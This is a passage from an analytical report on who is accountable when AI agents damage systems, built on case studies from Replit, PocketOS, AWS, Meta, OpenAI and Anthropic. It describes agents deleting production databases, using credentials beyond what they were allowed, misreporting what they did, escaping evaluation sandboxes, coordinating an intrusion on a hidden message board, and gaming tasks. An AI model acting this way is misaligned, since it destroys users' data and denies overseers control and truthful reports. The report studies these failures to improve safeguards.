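Under the EU rules, the second agent in the example couldn't approve the change, because it worked for the same engineer as the first. The payments team could instead run its own reviewing agent, give it the database's limit and prevent anyone outside the team from changing its instructions. This agent would have caught the mistake, and using it could plausibly satisfy Article 17 because it would be applying the payments team's decision about which changes are acceptable.

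A weaker arrangement might also satisfy the wording. A central department could run a reviewing agent that used the same model as the engineer's agents and had no information about the database. The functions would be independent, but the company wouldn't get the objective evaluation the requirement is meant to produce.

A person is still accountable for changes that an agent approves. An agent can't certify a company's accounts, sit on its board or hold a senior manager's role at a UK bank. If the payments team's agent approved a bad change, a regulator would want to speak to whoever had decided what the agent should check. The company should record that person's name and keep old versions of the agent's instructions, because the regulator may ask about them years later. The PRA, for example, published its notice on Abarca almost five years after TSB's migration.

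## Incidents at small companies

A company run by its founder may have nobody to question the person in charge, whereas TSB had a board and a regulator to do so after its migration failed. In three well-documented cases, an agent deleted such a company's production database, and no second person had to approve it. The founders' accounts and the vendors' replies make the events fairly clear, though some early coverage was wrong about whether the data was recovered.

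### SaaStr's contact database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. He wanted a web app for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies by SaaStr's count.

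Replit's apps then used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on a new feature could alter live records without special permission. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and says he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. But the freeze existed only in those messages. Hackaday (2025) reports that the agent ran a database push, a command that normally updates a database's structure to match the code. The platform didn't require Lemkin's approval before the command ran.

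When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He believed this at first, but on 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Four days later, Hackaday was still reporting that everything was lost. Replit's quick-start guide had described the rollback feature all along, according to The Stack (2025).

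Lemkin mostly blamed Replit. SaaStr's account comes closest to admitting fault when it says "we never thought" the two databases would be the same one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it doubted that an app he had built so quickly counted as "production". Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database.

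Replit responded by giving apps separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature when it launched that month. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the company's documentation, and began work on a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing. SaaStr doubts that a planning mode can enforce a freeze. Separating the databases matters more, because an agent restricted to the development database can damage only test data, even if it ignores a freeze.

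### DataTalks.Club's course platform, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. He described his case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list.

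Claude Code recommended keeping the new project separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also gave the agent his access to production with permission prompts turned off, as he later explained in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform found an empty list and started creating resources that already existed.
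2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it, and the production state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed running "destroy" as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. He thought this made sense and let it run.

Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and asks for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes a command with automatic approval. Anyone who had read the list of planned deletions could have seen the production database on it. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was real. That explains the duplicates better than the deletion, because "destroy" couldn't have deleted the old database until Terraform had an accurate list of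 production.

The command removed the database, the servers around it and the automatic backups. The platform held two and a half years of students' work, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to move to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his bill to get a quick answer.

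Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault because he had delegated commands he should have checked and had never fully tested his backups. He told Rootly that he didn't blame Claude, though he was annoyed to learn that deleting an AWS database also deletes its backups. Afterwards he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups outside Terraform's control, and had a program restore one every night to check that it worked. He didn't add a second approver. He said it would be overkill for one person to submit a change and then approve it himself.

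### PocketOS's rental bookings, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, but it gave access to everything in the account.

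The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so they were deleted too. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but a deletion requested through the programming interface took effect immediately, without a confirmation step. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

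By Saturday, rental customers were arriving to collect cars and PocketOS's clients had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway recovered the data from separate, off-site disaster backups. Crane confirmed this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). His original post still circulates without the correction, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss". The incident disrupted PocketOS's customers, but the loss of three months of bookings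 was temporary.

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and all five reforms he demanded were for vendors to make. One of his main complaints was that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

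Both have a point. A token confined to the test environment would probably have saved the database. But Crane needed to manage domains, presumably for live services, and the only way Abdelwahab describes to limit access to that kind of work is a login system meant for outside apps. A token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through its API would also take effect only after 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. After the recovery, Crane softened his tone towards Railway and offered to help improve its tools.

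### A television edit that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to a server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about AI being involved, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The article's headline still presented the agent's role as fact.

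TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the new premiere as 2027. By 19 October, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) had reported TV4's denial.

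The only evidence that an agent was involved at TV4 is what anonymous sources told one newspaper, which is too little to count the case with the other three. Human error doesn't rule out an agent, since a person could have given one too much access. TV4 might also prefer to cite human error because it is less embarrassing.

### One person in most of the roles

The payment example had five candidates to question after an outage. In the three database cases, the founder filled most of those places.

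| Role | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Lemkin | Grigorev | Crane names nobody else |
| Approver of the deletion | Nobody | Grigorev, who let it run | Nobody |
| System owner | Lemkin | Grigorev | Crane |
| Whoever set the agent's access | Replit | Grigorev | Crane created the token; Railway decided what it allowed |
| Responsible executive | Lemkin | Grigorev | Crane |

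None of the accounts mentions a colleague who could have refused the deletion, or a superior who could later demand an explanation. At DataTalks.Club the only objection to sharing the set-up came from the agent, and Grigorev could overrule it. He gave a public account of his mistakes voluntarily, since the company had no forum, in Bovens's sense, that could require one.

Nobody inside SaaStr or PocketOS was in a position to question the founder, so the argument was about the vendors. The vendors had real faults, and public pressure seems to have got quick results. But neither Replit nor Railway could require its customer to explain a decision. At PocketOS, Crane said he hadn't known what a powerful token could do. A manager might have asked him why it was stored in a project file and whether he should have checked.

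A second person would have helped during these incidents only if the system had held the action for their approval. At SaaStr and PocketOS the agent acted within seconds, so a colleague could have done little to stop it, though they might have questioned the shared database or the token beforehand. DataTalks.Club is the best case for a second approver, who could have seen the mistake in a list of the resources, and there was no urgent reason to continue.

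All three founders also got their data back from a copy that somebody else kept. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, point out that in each case the agent couldn't reach the layer that saved the data. They ran small AI models on tasks with hidden hazards across nine database systems. With the systems as supplied, the share of trials in which protected records were permanently lost ranged from none of 432 on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. More than half of the losses involved only a spare copy of one table, and the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have allowed recovery. Still, whoever chooses the database and its backups has considerable influence over how much data one mistake destroys, and a founder can make that choice alone.

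### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Two of the cases became famous partly because the agent seemed to confess. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

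A person who confesses may remember what they were thinking, but a language model asked why it did something generates an answer from the text available to it, which can include its instructions, the commands it ran and the user's complaint. It can give a plausible motive whether or not that motive had any part in the original action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and questions whether existing tests can measure how faithful they are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour. If so, they could help people anticipate what an agent will do, but they wouldn't establish why it deleted a particular database.

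Lemkin's questions also shaped the agent's answers. Tom's Hardware quotes one of them: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its offences. Lemkin then had it score the severity of its conduct out of 100. He already had reason to doubt its answers. On the eighth day, before he discovered the deletion, he had asked it for a letter of apology. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he complained the letter was full of half-truths. The agent was also wrong about whether a rollback would work, the one important point that Lemkin could check. Yet SaaStr's account gives the "panic" as the reason for the deletion.

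Agents can be unreliable even when reporting what they did, which is easier than explaining why they did it. Kaya and colleagues got no usable report from the agent in at least 20 per cent of the trials that ended in damage, usually because it had already used up its allotted turns. Of the reports that agents did write, at least 4 per cent missed or denied the change. The agents ran on small models, and larger ones may do better, but an investigator should still compare an agent's report with the database's own records.

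The commands and permissions are much better evidence than the agent's own explanation. At PocketOS, an investigator can use the request to Railway and the token's access to explain how the deletion was possible, without a theory about the agent's motives. An agent's explanation can still suggest where to look. If it mentions an assumption about test environments, an investigator can check whether the volume was shared between environments.

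Researchers can also test a suspected cause by experiment. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents on isolated systems, each in two versions. One contained the hazard that the report blamed, and the other was the same except for that hazard. They ran current models on both and measured the difference:

effect of the hazard = rate of harm with it − rate of harm without it

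An experiment based on the Replit case compared an app whose tests used the live database with a control whose tests used a temporary one. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. With so few control sessions, the true control rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, but the gap would remain large. The result supports the view that sharing a database was a cause. It doesn't show that Lemkin's agent deleted his data in the same way, since the experiment used newer models and had them run tests, while Hackaday attributed the loss to a database push.

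Wang and colleagues' results also help explain why eleven warnings in capital letters might fail. In their tests, repeating a rule left most of the harm in place. Harm fell for all five models, in one case to 2 per cent, when each tool's output was followed by a warning that named the danger and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the production database. Lemkin couldn't have written such a warning, because he didn't know that the databases were the same.

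### Which incidents become public

These three cases are public because the founders chose to publish them, and each had an audience or a reason to seek one. Lemkin was already posting daily about his experiment, and his post about the deletion had almost 2.5 million views. Grigorev has a newsletter and has taught more than 100,000 people. Crane was trying to get his data back and invited reporters to contact him. An employee whose agent deletes a company's database usually can't publish the logs, and the employer has good reasons not to.

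The dramatic cases are also easier to notice. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, while an agent that slightly miscalculates refunds may go undetected for months. Near misses rarely make news. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations of what could happen. It also records how each event came to light, but it can't include events that nobody disclosed.

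Even published reports need checking. Wang and colleagues compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed sources available and corrected 76 of them, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Two more conflicted with their sources, including the television edit, and seven remained unconfirmed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which collected cases from GitHub, found that reports also often leave out the user's exact instructions, which makes it hard to judge how far the operator caused the failure.

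These three public incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many small companies let agents work near production without losing anything. They also don't show that agents do more damage at small companies than at large ones, since founders may be freer to talk about the damage.

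## Incidents at large companies and AI laboratories

A large company usually has colleagues who can refuse a change and managers who can question whoever made it. Outsiders seldom see those conversations, so they have to rely on the company's public statement and on what employees tell reporters. Those accounts conflicted after the best-known incident.

### The Cost Explorer outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending on cloud computing, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had contributed to the 13-hour interruption. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make some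 changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

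Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. An AWS spokesperson called the event brief, but in its published reply Amazon didn't give a duration or address the claim that Kiro deleted an environment. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

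The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but didn't deny that one had happened. It had told the newspaper that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon. The location affects which manager should explain the outage, but doesn't show whether the AI tool contributed.

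The two sides disagree about the December outage less than their statements suggest. Both accept that the service failed while an engineer was using Kiro with too much access. In its reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that the engineer could act alone, and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder also mentions new staff training.

### Whether "user error" rules out a missing control

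If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage needed four things to happen together:

1. The agent chose to delete the environment.
2. The role it was using allowed the deletion.
3. The engineer either approved the deletion or had let the agent run without asking.
4. Nobody else had to consent.

Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage. Amazon's explanation concerns the second and perhaps the third, while the newspaper's sources emphasised the first and the fourth. "User error" and "missing control" can therefore both be correct. They may even describe the same fault, since a role with too much access can let an engineer change production directly, without a colleague's usual approval.

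The choice of explanation still affects who has to answer for the outage. "User error" points to the engineer. But if the role had broader permissions than expected, the engineer may not have known about them, and whoever configured the role may have made the mistake. The lack of a second approval points to whoever set AWS's rules for production access. Amazon hasn't said publicly which user made the error.

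The Decoder sees a tension between the new safeguards and Amazon's claim that users were simply at fault. That is a fair point, but adding safeguards doesn't amount to admitting fault. Amazon says it reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers, and a company can add safeguards that go beyond the immediate cause. Still, if the role had been the only weakness, correcting it would have been enough. Mandatory peer review suggests that Amazon also saw a problem in letting one person act alone.

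How much AWS's peer review rule helps depends on whether colleagues review each grant of production access or each production change. A colleague reviewing a grant of access might notice that a role is too broad, but won't see the agent's later decision to delete something. They could refuse the deletion only if they had to approve each change. The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

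Amazon's "not AI" is harder to accept. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand, and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. This shows that an outage was possible without an agent, but not that it was equally likely. A rough formula separates the two questions:

outages = harmful actions attempted × share the role allows × share nobody stops

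Suppose engineers attempt a harmful deletion in one of every 10,000 tasks and agents in one of every 1,000. With the same badly configured role and no second approver, the agents would cause ten times as many outages for the same number of tasks. If the two rates were equal, Amazon would be right to call the agent's part a coincidence. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Giving the role fewer permissions would help in either case.

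### Amazon's shopping site in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon initially cited "a software code deployment" as the cause.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, examined the failures at a weekly operations meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, but the newspaper had seen both versions. In a note obtained by CNBC, Treadwell wrote that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction"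 for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon would begin requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement exists (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). It repeated the denial in a blog post and noted that the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims. The company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

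The deleted line and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. "AI-assisted changes" is a wider category than "AI-written code", since an engineer can type every line of a change that an agent recommended. The document also described a pattern over several months, while Amazon was counting incidents from about one week. These differences don't explain why the line was deleted, and someone may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was accurate but embarrassing.

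In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The tool's advice was part of the cause, even if an engineer reading the same page might have made the same mistake. Amazon adds that its systems let the team's user error have a broader impact than it should have. It therefore blames both a user error and a missing control, which had seemed to be competing explanations after the Cost Explorer outage.

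The engineer should explain why they didn't check the advice. But somebody was also responsible for the wiki page, and somebody else for the systems that let the error spread, and neither would appear in the record of the change. The agent probably wouldn't either, because according to Amazon it didn't write any of the code.

Under the reported sign-off rule, a senior engineer who might have known that the wiki was out of date would have seen this change only if its author had declared that AI helped with it. Requiring sign-off based on the system affected would avoid that problem, because the company can tell which system a change touches without asking how the engineer got the idea. Treadwell may have meant this kind of requirement by "controlled friction". If it applied to everyone who changed critical systems, it would also be consistent with Amazon's denial that it had a special rule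 for AI users.

Amazon says it has dealt with the issue and updated its internal guidance. Correcting one page should stop that mistake, but an agent can still take bad advice from other outdated pages.

### Advice that exposed data at Meta

Bad advice from an agent also led to an incident at Meta in March 2026. Jyoti Mann first reported it in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. Meta confirmed that the incident happened, so the basic events are better supported than if they rested on anonymous sources alone, but most of the detail comes from one news organisation.

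The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes an incident that began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee acted on the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could access systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

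As far as the reports show, the agent contributed only by posting text, and a person made the change that exposed the data. An agent's access limits what it can change by itself, but an employee who follows its advice acts with their own permissions. A company that gives its agents read-only access to production, as Amazon's Kiro team did for diagnosing alarms, therefore still has to decide who checks the agents' recommendations.

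A permission prompt before the post would have given the engineer a chance to read the answer, but the engineer might not have caught the mistake, because they had relied on the agent for the analysis. The employee who followed the advice was better placed to consider how it would affect access to the data. Requiring a second approval for access changes would also have protected against bad advice from a person.

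The engineer should answer for using the agent, and the team that ran the tool should answer for letting it post without consent. The employee who made the change should explain what they checked. The published accounts don't make clear whether the forum labelled the answer as an agent's work, which matters because an employee might reasonably give more weight to an answer that appeared to come from an engineer. The accounts also don't describe a remedy.

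### OpenAI's research systems in July 2026

At OpenAI, agents changed internal systems in ways no operator had asked for. In July 2026, the company was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to stay on isolated computers, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also interfered with OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which staff relied on but customers didn't use.

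OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took the service down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual computers used by agents. They also reached "cloud secrets", which usually means passwords and keys. The company reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked.

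An automated security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day its staff connected the activity with the intrusion at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board, and some cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. But the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

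The decision to restart therefore needs the most explanation. Rebuilding the service was a reasonable response to an outage, but, as in the payment example, the responders lacked information that another team already had. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who approved the restart.

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct partly to training, in which some had gained higher scores by cheating. The choice of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. The agents kept looking for answers instead of stopping. The company is still accountable, since people chose the tasks and decided which safeguards to run. OpenAI says it hadn't applied the protections it uses for customers to these evaluations, or run the monitors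 it used elsewhere to read models' reasoning.

In one exchange, an agent accepted another agent's consent to an attack on Hugging Face's systems. The first agent had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused before running code there. The other agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived and continued, although neither agent had the authority to permit the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a technical control that accepts approval only from an account agents can't use would be safer.

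OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate warrants some caution because the company refined its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results still support the view that a missing safeguard contributed.

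OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and delayed some training. It also introduced stronger isolation and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluations where models at or above a certain capability use tools. The change most relevant to accountability inside the company is to its incident plan, for which OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

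That rule gives particular people a duty and makes stopping the default. A fast agent can do a lot in thirty minutes, though, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. Someone will then have to answer for the settings that determine when a shutdown occurs.

OpenAI did not publicly name any employee as the person at fault, but it did submit its account to some outside scrutiny. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. An update added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check what the models had done inside OpenAI's network. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis doesn't cover the agents' access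 to the research cluster on 19 July, the most serious intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### Anthropic's October report

Most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 involved other organisations' websites, so they are less relevant to changes to a company's own systems. However, they show how hard it can be to identify an operator when an automated process chooses where an agent works.

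Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on a server they shouldn't have used, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, or got around limits on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It didn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request, but some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the White House among the organisations affected. In its own text, Anthropic says only that it briefed the White House.

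The Philadelphia case is the best documented. An automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and on 18 July the model submitted a false tip through the police department's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited several actions, including logging in and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

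The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after its submission, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

No employee chose the police website or told the model to send a tip. But whoever designed the process let an agent act on pages nobody had checked, and whoever wrote the instructions didn't mention forms. These people had more control over the outcome than anyone watching the run. Anthropic hasn't publicly named them.

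Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as instructed. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for software developers, reports that Anthropic also thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. The unclear instructions seem to explain the false tip better than persistence does, since nothing in the published account suggests that the model was working around an obstacle.

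Anthropic had already strengthened its monitoring after earlier incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible defence against escapes, but the police form was on the open web, which the process was meant to visit. Knight Capital also found that a control built for one failure may not detect another.

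After the October review, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such conduct. This protects outsiders much better than adding another instruction would. But it can't be permanent for agents whose work requires the internet. Anthropic also acknowledges that people give its models ambiguous tasks every day.

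### The five cases compared

In the published accounts, no company names an employee as responsible for these incidents. Amazon came closest by attributing both of its outages to user error. "Second approval" in the table means consent from someone other than the operator before the harmful action.

| Case | Permission | Second approval | Stated cause | Later remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent had the operator's access, which was broader than expected | Not required, according to the Financial Times | User error in configuring access, according to Amazon | Mandatory peer review for production access; staff training |
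| Amazon retail incident involving AI, March 2026 | Engineer acted on an AI tool's advice | Not reported | Inaccurate advice from an old wiki; systems let the error spread | Updated guidance; Amazon denies a new sign-off rule |
| Meta, March 2026 | Agent could post on an internal forum; an employee acted on its advice | Not reported for the employee's change | Agent posted without its operator's approval, according to The Information | Not reported |
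| OpenAI research systems, July 2026 | Agents exceeded the access intended for isolated tests | No person approved the intrusions | Model behaviour, missing safeguards and poor escalation of warnings | Stronger isolation and monitoring; clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run |
| Anthropic, false police tip, July 2026 | Agent could use live websites; instructions didn't exclude forms | None reported | Instructions that didn't rule out submitting forms | Process shut down; validation step added; live internet access turned off for internal evaluations |

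## How responsibility is divided after a failure

None of the companies in those five cases publicly named an employee as responsible, but someone at each one still had to explain what went wrong. AI vendors' terms of service usually leave responsibility with the customer, so a company can expect little help from its vendor in working out who has to explain a failure.

### What vendors leave to the company

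*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers read the documents independently and discussed unclear clauses until they agreed. Across all nine providers, users get rights over the code that a tool produces and take responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful.

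The providers differ more in how they treat losses. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover the vendor's costs from certain claims. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over its models' output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. If an administrator turns off a filter, the company could therefore lose that protection.

Some of these documents are consumer terms, such as Anthropic's, which limit its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. A large company may negotiate better terms, but even a generous commercial contract would only move money between the vendor and the company.

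Treude points out that the terms treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, no matter how much the agent did by itself. He suggests separating responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change, and merging or deploying it. He also notes that developers may see the terms only when they create an account. An engineer whose employer set up the account may never have seen them.

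### Five ways to divide responsibility

The five candidates in the payment example correspond to five ways of dividing responsibility inside the company. Four tests help compare them. Control means a person could decide what the agent did or was able to do. Knowledge means they knew about the danger or had good reason to find out. Capacity to prevent means they had the time, skill and authority to prevent the failure. Incentive means holding them accountable would lead people in the same job to do something useful next time.

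| Who answers | Control | Knowledge | Capacity to prevent | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chose the task and started the agents | Didn't know the database's limit | Could have asked the payments team | Run fewer agents and ask more questions |
| Approver | Could refuse the change | Same as the operator, being the same person | Could have withheld consent and asked | Check before clicking |
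| System owner | Had no say over this change | Knew the limit | Could have written an automatic check | Build checks and insist on being asked |
| Team that runs the agent tools | Set the approval rule and the agents' access | Knew the rule but not the limit | Could have required the owner's consent | Choose safer defaults |
| Executive | Allowed agents on payment systems | Depended on what staff reported | Could have delayed or limited their use | Ask for evidence first |

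Under the simplest rule, operators answer for their agents' actions as if they had done the work themselves. A manager then knows whom to call, and operators have a reason not to start more agents than they can check. But operators often don't know what commands their agents are running, as they would if they typed the commands themselves. Hochstein argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that agents can act in ways people would never have expected, and he thinks their behaviour will become harder to reason about as models improve.

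That excuses less than it seems to. An operator can't predict which step an agent will get wrong, but can expect mistakes. Alenezi gives the arithmetic for a task with n steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability p:

chance that the whole task succeeds = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. Still, someone who runs ten agents on a payment system without checking the results is taking a foreseeable risk. It seems fair to hold operators accountable for what they delegated, including the task, the instructions, the access they passed on and the checks they made, but not for a setting they couldn't see.

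If the approver shares responsibility, the operator may submit rough work because a colleague will check it, and the colleague may approve it quickly because the operator has presumably tested it. Asking them different questions reduces this problem. CloudBees' *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026) proposes that developers explain why they suggested a change and that reviewers explain what they checked. Each then answers fully for one decision. This does not help when one engineer fills both roles, as in the example.

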